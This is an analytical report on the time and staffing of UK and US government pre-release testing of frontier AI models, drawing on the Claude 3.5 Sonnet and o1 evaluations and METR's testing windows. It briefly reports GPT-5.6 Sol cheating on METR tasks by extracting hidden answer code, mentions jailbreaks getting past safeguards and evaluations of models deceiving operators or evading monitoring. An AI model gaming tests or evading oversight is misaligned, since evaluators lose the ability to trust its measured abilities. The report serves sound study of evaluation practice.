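# How much time and staff government testing of frontier AI models takes before release

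## What government testers do, and what counts as time and effort

In pre-deployment testing, someone outside the company that built an AI model examines it before release. Governments have been doing this since 2023 for some frontier models, meaning general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available when they appear. Two public bodies run the programmes covered here, the AI Security Institute in the United Kingdom (the UK institute) and the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in the United States (the US centre). Late in 2024 they published joint tests of two models, Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. The number of weeks and people each assessment takes determines how many models a government can test in a year.

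### Two bodies and their names

The UK institute grew out of a taskforce that the British government set up in the spring of 2023. That May, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street and got each of them to agree to give the taskforce their latest models before release. No other country had such an agreement, according to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The taskforce was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce, then the Frontier AI Taskforce, and from November 2023 the AI Safety Institute, according to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, Kyle put weapons, cyber-attacks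 and crime at the centre of its work and dropped bias and freedom of speech.

Its American counterpart is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency in the Department of Commerce. NIST formally established it in February 2024, according to Jackson's *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024). It was also called the AI Safety Institute, so "AISI" in a 2024 document can mean either body. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quoted Lutnick complaining of "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The name changed again in 2026, adding an S to the acronym. The new name fits President Trump's campaign to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super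 intelligence", described in Hendrix's *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (2026). Journalists were using it by 12 October, when Reuters published *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

By November the US centre had no permanent director, its officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Of these changes, the end of publication most hinders anyone trying to work out how long the centre's tests take. Congress has not yet established the centre in law, though a House committee advanced a bill to do so in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

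### Access by agreement

Both bodies see models early because the companies let them. In 2023 the companies promised Sunak "early or priority access", and officials then had to find out what that meant. They asked for the weights, the numbers that make up the trained network and the most valuable thing an AI company owns, but the companies refused. According to TIME, officials soon saw that a chat interface was enough for the tests they planned, and later conceded in private that asking for the weights had been a mistake. Under the compromise, testers connect to a model on the company's computers, and the company keeps no logs of the tests and does not ask testers to identify themselves.

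This arrangement affects how long a test can last. A team with its own copy of the weights could test for as long as it liked, but a team with a connection has only until the company closes the connection or releases the model. It can continue testing after release, when the public is already using the model.

The US centre signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They were memoranda of understanding with no legal force. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* records that it had renegotiated the earlier ones. Developers often give the centre versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This presumably saves evaluators a lot of work, because they can test what a model can do without first having to get past its refusals.

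Neither body approves releases. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, 2023) said that the new body was "not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions and would not aim to designate any system as safe. In the US, President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), invites developers to give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The order states that nothing in that part authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The White House finalised the voluntary framework in August but did not publish it, according to *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026).

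The British arrangement proved fragile. In September 2026 the White House asked companies to withhold new models from the UK institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) noted that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. The institute regained access after 17 days, but it still has no legal power to demand it (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). By 12 October its scientists were evaluating the latest generation of models, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

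It is unclear whether Britain will legislate. According to Smith's comment piece *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (2026), a clause the government tabled in October would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. In December, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for compulsory independent testing, saying that Britain might lose access to technology developed overseas if it acted alone (*Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, Business Quarter, 2026). Ministers may reconcile the two positions by distinguishing a power to test on demand from a duty to test every model.

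Nobody has to sign off on an assessment, so it has no fixed end point. The testers stop when they have learned enough or when their time with the model runs out, and outsiders often cannot tell why they stopped.

### What the testers examine

In the 2023 founding paper the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology set out four areas for the UK institute:

- abilities that could help someone do harm, for instance in cybercrime, biology or chemistry
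- effects on society, such as biased outputs and manipulation
- the strength of a model's safeguards
- loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators or copy itself

The 2025 change of remit narrowed the second of these. The US centre's list is shorter. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as the main risks covered by the centre's unclassified evaluations. The centre also assesses models from foreign rivals.

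Some of this work is largely automatic, with software giving the model a set of questions or tasks and scoring the answers. Other parts need people throughout. In red teaming, experts probe a model by hand for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards. Elicitation is work on the prompts, tools and settings that bring out the most a model can do in a test. A model that fails a hacking task with a bare prompt may pass with better tools and more attempts, so evaluators who skip this step will report that the model is weaker than it is. The founding paper listed that error as a research problem. Elicitation also has no natural end, because another week might always turn up a better prompt, so evaluators partly choose how long a test lasts.

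### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

There are several ways to measure the time and effort a test takes. The access window is the number of days testers can use a model before its release. End-to-end time is the longer calendar period from the start of preparation to a finished report, including checks on the results. Effort is measured in person-weeks, each equal to one evaluator working for one week. Throughput is the number of assessments an institute can complete in a year.

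In a hypothetical case, six evaluators spend three weeks on a model. They choose their tests and set up their tools in the first week, have access to the model in the second, and check the results and write the report in the third. The access window is one week, the end-to-end time is three weeks, and the effort is 6 × 3 = 18 person-weeks. Newspapers could defensibly report this as either a one-week or a three-week test.

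If the team goes straight from one model to the next for 48 weeks of the year, its throughput is 16 models a year. Hiring a second team of six would double throughput to 32 and might shorten companies' wait for a test to start, but each test would still take three weeks and 18 person-weeks.

The institute could instead put all twelve people on the same model. At best, this would halve the time to a week and a half and leave effort and throughput the same as with two teams. The time will rarely fall that far, because some steps can't be divided among more people. Extra staff don't make a model finish a long task sooner, and they can't check a result until the model has produced it.

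The arithmetic behind the example is a single division:

throughput = person-weeks available in a year ÷ person-weeks per assessment

Any one of these figures can be worked out from the other two, but when an institute publishes its headcount and the number of models it has tested, the headcount may not match the number of staff available for testing. Many people at the UK's AI Security Institute do other work. By its own description, the institute also researches ways to control and align AI systems, awards grants and briefs policymakers. Counting all its staff as testers overstates the work that went into each assessment. In the American case, using the centre's headcount can understate the work, because it leaves out evaluators from elsewhere in government who may join in. They do so partly through a taskforce called TRAINS, which by May 2026 drew on more than ten agencies, according to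 NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

The division also assumes that models arrive at even intervals. If three companies release models in the same fortnight, an institute with ample capacity on average can still be short of staff.

### Building a test and running it again

Evaluators can reuse some of their work from one model to the next. Before anyone can measure whether a model helps with dangerous chemistry, for example, somebody has to write the questions, get specialists to check them, find out how well people do on them and build the software that runs and scores the test. This takes the same effort whether the institute then tests one model or thirty. Evaluators have to repeat the other work for each model: connecting to the company's system, elicitation, red teaming, reading the outputs and writing the report.

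Institutes can share the fixed part of the work. The UK institute gives away Inspect, its framework for running evaluations, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the US, already use it. Outside companies can also do some of the fixed work. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the AI company Scale published a chemistry benchmark (a standard set of test problems) called DualChem in October 2026, the first from its partnership with the US centre. Agencies can reuse it to test many models.

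If F is the fixed effort in a year, c the effort each model needs and N the number of models tested, the total effort is F + cN and the average per model is F/N + c. Suppose, again with invented figures, that building and maintaining the tests takes 200 person-weeks a year and each model takes 18. An institute that tests five models then spends an average of 58 person-weeks on each, and one that tests twenty spends 28. In both cases, testing one more model takes 18 person-weeks. Dividing a whole budget by the number of models gives the average, which is the right figure for judging what the programme costs but overstates what an extra model would add.

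Fixed and per-model effort are less distinct in practice than in the algebra. Once every new model passes a test, it can no longer measure differences between them, and the evaluators have to build a harder one. If that happens with each new generation, much of the "fixed" work has to be repeated every few models.

### Compute thresholds and the number of models covered

A rule that made testing compulsory would have to define which models it covered. Regulators have often done this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply. Training compute is the total number of calculations that go into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. A common rule of thumb puts it at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) times the number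 of tokens (the word fragments in the training data). The six comes from roughly two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out how the parameters should change. A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The usual thresholds are 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, so this model would fall just above the lower one and far below the higher.

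Compute is a convenient threshold because a company can estimate it before training starts, and nobody has to test the model to know whether it falls above or below. But it is a rough guide to danger, since better methods can produce the same ability with less compute. Trump's 2026 order bases the threshold on ability instead. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered", using a classified benchmark of their skill at cyber operations. This may identify the worrying models more accurately, but somebody has to run the benchmark, even on models that turn out to fall below the threshold.

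While testing is voluntary, an institute that lacks the staff to test every model can choose the ones that worry it most. If a law required a finished test before release, the institute would lose that choice, and each covered model beyond its capacity would have to wait. If 30 models a year met the threshold, the single team in the example would test 16, and the other 14 would carry over to the next year. The government could then hire a second team, raise the threshold or ask for less thorough tests. Putting more people on each test to finish it sooner would not shorten the queue, because each assessment would still take 18 person-weeks.

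## The joint UK–US tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 22 October 2024, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. The UK institute and the US centre, then known as UK AISI and US AISI, had tested both models beforehand and wrote technical reports on Sonnet (US AISI and UK AISI) and o1 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Sonnet was the first model for which the two had shared results of parallel tests, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

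The tests were more parallel than joint, since evaluators at each body chose and ran their own, then compared notes on methods and on what the results meant. For Sonnet they covered four domains: biology, cyber operations, software and AI development, and safeguards (how reliably the model refuses harmful requests when someone tries to get round its refusals). For o1 they left safeguards out. They gave no reason, but OpenAI had supplied a version without all the protections it planned to release, so a safeguards test would have measured a version the public never used.

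The UK institute withheld its biology findings from both tests. If each domain tested by each institute counts as one strand of work, the published findings cover seven of the eight strands in the Sonnet test and five of the six in the o1 test. Any workload estimated from the reports is therefore too low.

### From trial runs to a report

In most of the tests the model worked as an agent, using software to take a series of actions on a computer. The software sends the model a description of the task and the tools it may use. The model replies with its reasoning and a command. The software runs the command on a sealed-off virtual machine, adds the output to the record and prompts the model for its next step. This repeats until the model submits an answer or runs out of messages. A model can fail a task it is able to do because it puts its commands in the wrong format, so evaluators have to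 find such failures and fix the cause before the score reliably measures the model's ability.

US AISI and UK AISI described four steps in testing Sonnet. Staff first ran trial versions of the tests on a development set, a batch of practice tasks that do not count towards the result, and read the outputs by hand for faults that might be limiting the model's performance. They then adjusted the prompts and the virtual machines, ran the full set of tests, and reviewed and wrote up the results. The practice tasks matter because tuning the tools on the real tasks inflates the score.

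Some faults appeared only in the full run. One of the UK institute's tools kept timing out because of changes to the institute's testing infrastructure, and some cyber tasks lacked the name of the machine the model was supposed to work on. Staff fixed both problems. They also reviewed submissions and marked right answers as correct even if the model had formatted them wrongly.

The routine took longer with o1. The early version OpenAI supplied had trouble calling tools and formatting its output. Staff rewrote prompts and added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, then ran the full set of tests and found that some problems remained. They went back to the practice tasks, made the bugs less frequent, and ran the full set again.

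METR, a research nonprofit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes, had the same trouble when it tested an earlier version of o1. According to the o1 system card, the safety document that accompanied the release (OpenAI, 2024), METR estimated that about 70% of the failures it saw were probably spurious, including failures to use the tools correctly. It had no information about the tool formats on which OpenAI had trained the model. A company could presumably save testers a good deal of debugging by providing that information with the model.

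The institutes say they carried out all of these steps, including preparing a report, during their period of access. Taken literally, this means they did two full runs, two rounds of debugging and at least a first write-up for o1 in that time. They gave the companies initial findings on both models before release.

### Counting the attempts

The US centre's main cyber test was Cybench, a public set of 40 challenges from "capture the flag" competitions, in which contestants break into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. Each model had ten attempts at each challenge, or 400 in total. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right string or had generated 100 messages. The maximum was therefore 40,000 messages per model, but the actual number was lower because successful attempts stopped early.

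The evaluators also ran older models through the same challenges to see how much each new model added. Testing Sonnet and three of these reference models took 1,600 attempts in total, and testing o1 and four reference models took 2,000. Sonnet solved 32.5% of the challenges at least once in ten attempts, compared with 35% for the best reference model. o1 solved 45%, including three cryptography problems no other model solved.

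The US centre evidently ran the reference models again for the o1 tests instead of reusing the earlier results, since their scores on individual challenges differ between the two reports. Those models were publicly available, so the centre could run them at any time. Only the unreleased model's attempts had to fit into the access window, and each full run of Cybench required 400 of them.

The UK institute used its own set of 47 cyber challenges, 32 of them private and 15 from a public competition. It scored models on whether they succeeded at least once in ten attempts, which implies 470 attempts per model. Sonnet solved 36% of the challenges rated at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice", someone with one to three years of professional experience, while the best reference model solved 29%. A month later, o1 also solved 36%, while the upgraded Sonnet, by then a reference model, solved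 46%.

For software and AI development, the US centre used nine tasks from MLAgentBench, a public benchmark in which an agent tries to improve a machine-learning program. Sonnet had five attempts at each task, 45 in total, and o1 had ten at each. The centre again described nine tasks for o1 but published results for only eight. The published average matches those eight, so the usable total was 80 attempts. On average, Sonnet achieved 57% of the best improvement that humans had made. o1 achieved 48%, about the same as the best reference model.

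The UK institute's software and reasoning tests were much larger. The tasks ranged from finding a fact on a website to repairing a broken server. Just over half of the task families came from METR. The sample counts add up to 1,825 attempts for Sonnet and 11,315 for o1.

The table gives the number of agent attempts by the model under test in one full run.

| Test set | Run by | Upgraded Sonnet | o1 |
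|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench challenges | US centre | 400 | 400 |
| MLAgentBench tasks | US centre | 45 | 80 |
| Private and public cyber challenges | UK institute | 470 | 470 |
| Software and reasoning tasks | UK institute | 1,825 | 11,315 |
| Total | | 2,740 | 12,265 |

Since staff ran the full set twice on o1, its real total may have been close to 24,500.

Almost all of the increase in attempts from Sonnet to o1 comes from a single family of tasks, Bugged Tools, in which the agent has to notice when one of its software tools gives a wrong result. The UK institute ran 1,000 attempts at these for Sonnet and 10,000 for o1. Software generates and scores them, so the extra 9,000 used computer time and added to model fees but took very little staff time. Without Bugged Tools, the total rises by 30%, from 1,740 to 2,265, so the fourfold increase in attempts doesn't mean o1 took four times as much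 work.

The biology testing included question-and-answer tests as well as agent attempts. The US centre used five of the eight question sets in LAB-Bench, a public benchmark of practical biology research. These had 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences, 33 on cloning, 108 on laboratory protocols, 181 on figures and 244 on tables, or 1,166 in total. The centre then repeated the sequence and cloning questions without software tools, adding 633. A further pass covered all eight sets, with 1,967 questions, and gave the model the option of declining to answer. If the evaluators ran every pass in full, each model that could handle both text and images answered 3,766 questions. For o1, they also rewrote 200 multiple-choice questions so that the model had to supply the answer itself, and asked it each cloning question 20 times. They did not repeat the sequence questions in this way because of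 the cost, as it would have taken 12,000 answers per model.

MLAgentBench is the best guide to how long the automated runs took, because its tasks involve training machine learning models. Most of Sonnet's attempts finished within four hours, though the limits on messages and tools allowed up to ten. At four hours each, 45 attempts would take 180 hours, or seven and a half days, if run one after another, and four hours if all run at once. The evaluators did not state how many attempts they ran at once or how much traffic Anthropic allowed. Unless Anthropic set a tight limit, a full run could have taken a day or two, and human work would have taken up most of the access window.

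### Work done by hand

Reading outputs is the largest staff task described in the reports. For the safeguards tests on Sonnet, the UK institute used a language model to judge whether each response had complied with a harmful request. To check those judgments, staff read at least 80 randomly chosen responses that had been scored as compliant, for each combination of model, question set and jailbreak (a prompt meant to get past a model's refusals). For one jailbreak, tried on two models with two question sets, that makes at least 320 responses. At two minutes each, which is only a guess, reading them would take one person about eleven hours. Staff also checked every result from a separate test in which the model acted as an agent.

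The US centre built its own judge, but the first version gave top marks to answers that staff did not think very helpful. Staff graded 50 examples by hand and revised the judge until it roughly agreed with them. This effort did not grow with the number of answers to be graded. The evaluators also saved effort by taking jailbreaks from earlier work or public sources and changing them little or not at all. The UK institute tuned none of its jailbreaks to the new Sonnet. The jailbreaks still got past the safeguards in most cases.

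UK experts also worked with Sonnet on three cyber challenges it had failed alone, giving hints or stepping in when it got stuck, to see how much help it needed. Sonnet finished none of them. This kind of probing takes an expert's full attention for every attempt, and the UK institute included none in its published cyber results for o1. The institute wrote that more manual probing would have been useful "given more time".

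For o1, the US centre instead had help from specialists at no fewer than four other agencies. Cyber specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency read transcripts of the Cybench attempts alongside the centre's experts. They gave opinions on how realistic the challenges were and what each model might manage in a real operation. The official summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, adds that specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology.

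The number of transcripts they read is unknown. Reading all 2,000 at ten minutes each would take 333 hours, or a little over eight person-weeks at 40 hours a week. They more likely read a sample. How much evaluators choose to read can change the staff time for an assessment by weeks without changing the published scores. The UK institute acknowledged that it had not inspected every transcript of its software tests, so some attempts it counted as failures may have failed only on formatting.

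### No dates, no headcount, no authors

According to both technical reports, the evaluators worked during "a limited period of access" before release. Neither report includes a start or end date for that access, or its length in days or hours. Neither includes the number of staff or a list of named authors, which would at least give a rough idea of the team's size.

The official summaries are no more precise. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* attributes the testing to "expert engineers, scientists, and subject matter specialists" from both bodies. OpenAI's system card mentions the government tests in one sentence and omits their results.

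The number of strands suggests a rough minimum number of staff, but not a total in person-weeks. If each evaluator worked on only one strand, the Sonnet test needed at least eight evaluators and the o1 test at least six, plus the outside specialists. But the same person may well have run both the cyber and software tests, which use similar tools, and a single strand could have occupied half a dozen people.

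### Bounds from the calendar

NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced the US centre's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on 29 August 2024. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet 54 days later, so the US centre had at most 54 days of access under its agreement before release.

This assumes that the centre received nothing before the announcement. In the announcement its director, Elizabeth Kelly, looked forward to "beginning" the technical work, which supports the assumption, although Anthropic could have signed a few days earlier or shared a model informally. The cap also assumes that testing was over by the release date. The agreements allow access after release as well, but the evaluators wrote that they ran the tests in the report before it. (In one passage they dated the release to 10 October, which would shrink the cap to 42 days.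 The introduction to the same report has 22 October, and so does the model's own identifier, so this must be a slip.)

The dates give only an upper limit on how long the testers had access. The access window could have been one week, since Anthropic may not have had a version worth testing until October.

For o1, the same reasoning gives 98 days, from the announcement to 5 December. According to OpenAI's system card, the outside experts whom OpenAI hired or invited to probe o1 had access to successive versions "starting in October 2024". If the government evaluators got access no earlier than those experts, they had at most 65 days, counting from 1 October. But the system card gives no start date for the government tests, and OpenAI might have given the two governments access first.

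The caps counted from 29 August do not apply to the UK institute, which needed no American agreement. Jackson quoted Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, as saying the company had already worked with the UK institute on a pre-deployment test of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on 20 June. Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, quoted Anthropic as saying that the institute tested a near-final version and shared its results with the US centre. If Anthropic had no upgraded version to share before the original's release, UK access to the upgrade lasted at most 124 days, a limit too loose to be much use.

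The June test made the UK institute's October work partly a repeat. The institute had already tested a close relative of the new model and could retry a jailbreak built for that relative. Whatever time the October work took is therefore a poor guide to how long a first assessment of an unfamiliar model would take.

The publication dates also put limits on the end-to-end time, if the work is taken to end with the published report. The Sonnet report appeared on 19 November, 28 days after the model's release, and the o1 report on 18 December, 13 days after. Testing came before release, so the end-to-end time was longer than this in both cases. The earliest the US centre could have started under the agreements was 29 August, which gives a maximum of 82 days for Sonnet and 111 for o1. These maximums exclude any preparation before the agreements, such as building the tests.

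The minimum figures assume that people were still working on the reports until they appeared. The reports may instead have been finished earlier and waiting for approval, which can take a fortnight, since two governments and a company all had an interest in the wording. METR's record shows that publication dates are a poor guide to how long the work took. Its *Evaluation reports* page has an entry for o1-preview, o1's predecessor, on 12 September 2024, the day OpenAI released that model. The entry for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 came on 31 January 2025, 101 days after the release of the upgraded Sonnet and 57 days after that of o1.

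The 13 days for o1, compared with 28 for Sonnet, are weak evidence that the evaluators had become faster. For o1, they had one fewer domain to write up and could use the Sonnet report as a template. Parts of the two reports are nearly identical.

### What more time would have added

The institutes called their findings preliminary and partial, and warned against reading them as a verdict on whether either model was safe to release. The versions they tested could differ from the ones the public received. In both reports, they wrote that they could have drawn firmer or clearer conclusions from longer evaluations that used more resources, tried more agent designs and followed the model in real use. In its cyber results for o1, the UK institute added that, because of the time constraints, it was "not able to provide an assessment of the ceiling of capabilities".

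The data mostly don't support testers' wish for more time when that means allowing a model more messages per attempt. When the US centre looked at how Sonnet would have done on Cybench with 50 messages per attempt instead of 100, the success rate fell by less than 1%, so a limit of 200 would probably not have raised it much. o1, however, kept solving more challenges at message counts where the other models had levelled off, so its result under the 100-message limit may understate what it could do.

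Giving people more time to improve the tests looks more valuable. Sonnet's performance rose when UK staff fixed the two faults in their cyber agent, which they took as a sign that further fixes might raise it again. They had tried only one agent design and had not adapted it to Sonnet's performance on particular tasks. In o1's software tests, they corrected only serious errors, so the scores may understate the abilities of o1, which had documented trouble with tools.

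There are also signs that checking was hurried. In the Sonnet test, some of the UK institute's software tasks did not get their intended number of attempts, and some samples were labelled "incomplete" with no indication of whether the model or the equipment had failed. The o1 report gives the model's success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks as 46% in an opening summary and 36% in the detailed results. It also introduces "three" reference models but lists four. Errors like these also appear in reports that were not rushed, but the institutes might have caught them with another week.

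Some of the studies the evaluators wanted would not fit into an access window of a few weeks. Both bodies wrote that they needed human uplift studies, which compare how people perform a task with and without the model's help. For biology, the US centre had in mind volunteers carrying out real laboratory procedures. It wrote that without such data, it remained unclear what o1's scores on biology questions meant for real-world risks. Such laboratory studies need recruits, laboratory space and time for the experiments.

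## How long tests take and how long testers are given

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from October 2024, is the closest thing to an official estimate of how long a test takes. It sorts the institute's tests into three tiers and gives a rough duration for each.

### Light, standard and elevated tests

Light tests (tier 1) are automated. Evaluators run questions and tasks across many areas, and a language model grades the open-ended answers using marking guides that specialists wrote. The tests take a few days, and checking and reporting the results brings the total to one or two weeks. The institute uses this tier to find possible problems quickly, and accepts that the scores are not very accurate and may greatly understate what the model can do.

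Standard tests (tier 2) take one to two weeks. Evaluators run them if a light test suggests that a model is more capable than its predecessors in a dangerous area. The evaluators adapt prompts and tools to the model by hand and devise new attacks on its safeguards. They may also study individual successes and failures and bring in experts for some red teaming.

Elevated tests (tier 3) follow a large jump in a model's ability or a worrying result in a standard test. They take several weeks and include full red teaming. Experts might take a model through the steps of a particular crime, or give it a broad goal such as making a lot of money and see how far it gets. This takes so much labour that they usually try each scenario only once. Elevated tests can also include human uplift studies.

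The institute gave both testing time and end-to-end time for light tests, but only testing time for the other tiers. If "a few days" means three to five, checking and reporting add two to eleven days to a light test. Adding the same amount to a standard test gives 9 to 25 days end to end. The true figure may be higher, since an expert's notes on a long session take more checking than scores do.

The institute called the scheme a pilot and a work in progress, and described the tiers as its "ideal end state". The durations are therefore closer to targets than to a record of past tests.

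Even so, the British tiers help to narrow down how long the Sonnet and o1 tests took. Evaluators did much of the work by hand but ran no uplift studies, which looks like standard-tier work and would mean one to two weeks of testing for each model. Two weeks is the better guess for o1, which needed two full runs. Both guesses are well within the limits from the calendar, the tightest of which was 54 days. They remain guesses because the US centre never said that it followed the British tiers.

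Testing a model that set off every trigger would take much longer. If "several weeks" means three to six, and each tier starts only after the previous one ends, the testing alone would take 31 to 61 days. Evaluators could shorten this by overlapping the tiers, or by going straight to red teaming when they already expect a big jump.

The scheme saves time only if the light tests identify the models that need a closer look. The institute listed this as an open scientific question, since a light test might miss an ability that a longer one would find. A test in June 2026 showed how hard an automated score can be to interpret. METR (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that it completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected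 answer. The estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it excluded them (with a margin of error from 13 to 11,400 hours), and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Before using such a score to decide whether to move up a tier, an institute would need people to read the transcripts, which is the kind of work that light tests are supposed to avoid.

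### The pilot on Llama 3.1

In one example of light testing, the UK, US and Singapore institutes ran three public benchmarks on Llama 3.1 405B in October and November 2024, after Meta had published the model's weights. The benchmarks were GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems; SQuAD2.0, which tests reading comprehension and includes questions that have no answer in the text; and MMMLU, which tests knowledge in fourteen languages. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the exercise as a proof of concept. The institutes wanted to learn how to test together, and they acknowledged that at least two of the benchmarks were probably too easy to tell strong models apart.

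The report dates the work only to "between October and November" and says technical staff met weekly. The network was due to present the results in San Francisco on 20 November, so the work lasted at most 50 days if it began no earlier than 1 October. By the tiers' timetable, an institute working alone would need one to two weeks for automated tests of this sort. The comparison is rough because nobody was working to a release date, and at least the UK and US institutes were also testing Sonnet for part of the period.

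The three institutes spent some of the time finding out why their scores disagreed. All three gave the model eight worked examples before each GSM8K problem and asked it to reason step by step, and two of them used the same eight examples. Singapore still got 89.9%, while the US got 96.4% and the UK 94.8%. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the final answer and how long an answer it allowed. Singapore's score then rose to 96.2%. A team working alone against a deadline could easily have published the original score, which was more than six points too low.

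On SQuAD2.0, the institutes deliberately varied their prompts. The US team spent extra time on detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering, and the model scored 82.7 out of 100. It scored 73.3 for the UK team, which gave only basic instructions, and 77.5 for Singapore, which gave basic instructions and four examples. The prompts differed in several ways at once, so it is unclear how much of the gap came from the extra time. But a nine-point gap on an easy test suggests that a team with too little time for elicitation could seriously underrate a model.

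Since anyone could download Llama 3.1, the testers could repeat a run whenever they found a fault, with no access window to limit them.

### How long outside testers have had

Government testers have not published how long they get access to models, but some private testers have. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the blogger miclchen, is the fullest collection of the durations published by OpenAI and outside evaluators. Most of these durations concern METR.

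The table puts those figures alongside two tests from 2026 for which the length of access is unknown.

| Model | Tester | Days | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7, with an earlier version | OpenAI, quoted by miclchen |
| o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | METR | 15 or about 21 | OpenAI and METR, quoted by miclchen |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | About 21 of testing; 28 from first access to release | METR, quoted by miclchen |
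| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Red team for prompt injection | About 14 | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | METR | About 14 | METR, quoted by miclchen |
| Claude Mythos (April 2026) | UK institute | Unknown; findings 6 days after announcement | UK institute |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (June 2026) | METR | Unknown | METR |

(Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material that a model reads, so that it follows them instead of its user's.)

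METR's four testing windows range from one to three weeks and average a little over two. They do not get steadily longer or shorter. The longest was for GPT-5, and the next was shorter.

Two of the entries show how much the reported length of a test depends on what people count. For o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI wrote that the work spanned 15 days, while METR wrote that it took three weeks. METR may have included preparation or writing that OpenAI left out. The dates for GPT-5 are clearer. METR got its first version of the model on 10 July 2025 and had preliminary results 22 days later, on 1 August. OpenAI released the model six days after that, on 7 August. A company could truthfully claim four weeks of outside testing for the same work that METR describes as taking three.

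These figures are weak evidence about government access. They all concern OpenAI models, and METR concentrates on what a model can do on its own, while the two institutes also cover biology and cyber operations. Testing more domains need not take more days, since different people can test them at the same time. OpenAI may also give governments access earlier or later than it gives METR. Microsoft's red team spent "several weeks" testing GPT-5 with more than 70 experts, but miclchen points out that Microsoft is OpenAI's largest investor, so its access is a poor guide to an outsider's.

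If government windows are similar, though, they leave little time for elevated tests. A light test followed by a standard one takes 10 to 19 days, not counting checking or reporting. That leaves at most four days in a two-week window and two to eleven days in a three-week window, but full red teaming takes several weeks. Under the tier scheme, testing is therefore most likely to run past the deadline for the models that most need a long test.

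Evaluators partly make up for short windows with information from the developer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave METR access to the final version, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning, along with a guide to setting up its coding tools. The guide should have helped METR avoid some of the tool problems it had with o1. When its own measurement proved unreliable, METR relied on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that the model was not far beyond others in software and research tasks. METR also based its judgment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max partly on what OpenAI told it about the model's training and expected abilities. Relying on the developer's information saves time but makes the assessment less independent. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, although METR says it changed no conclusions because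 of this.

METR has also started doing longer risk assessments that do not depend on a release date. *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists two in 2026, one from February to March and the other from August to October. They may have lasted up to two and three months respectively, several times as long as any window in the table. In its GPT-5.6 Sol post, METR explained that some questions need more than a traditional pre-release test. To find out whether a model has merely learned to evade its developer's monitoring, for example, evaluators need deep access to the company's internal systems, which such a test does not provide.

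### Claude Mythos and testing after the announcement

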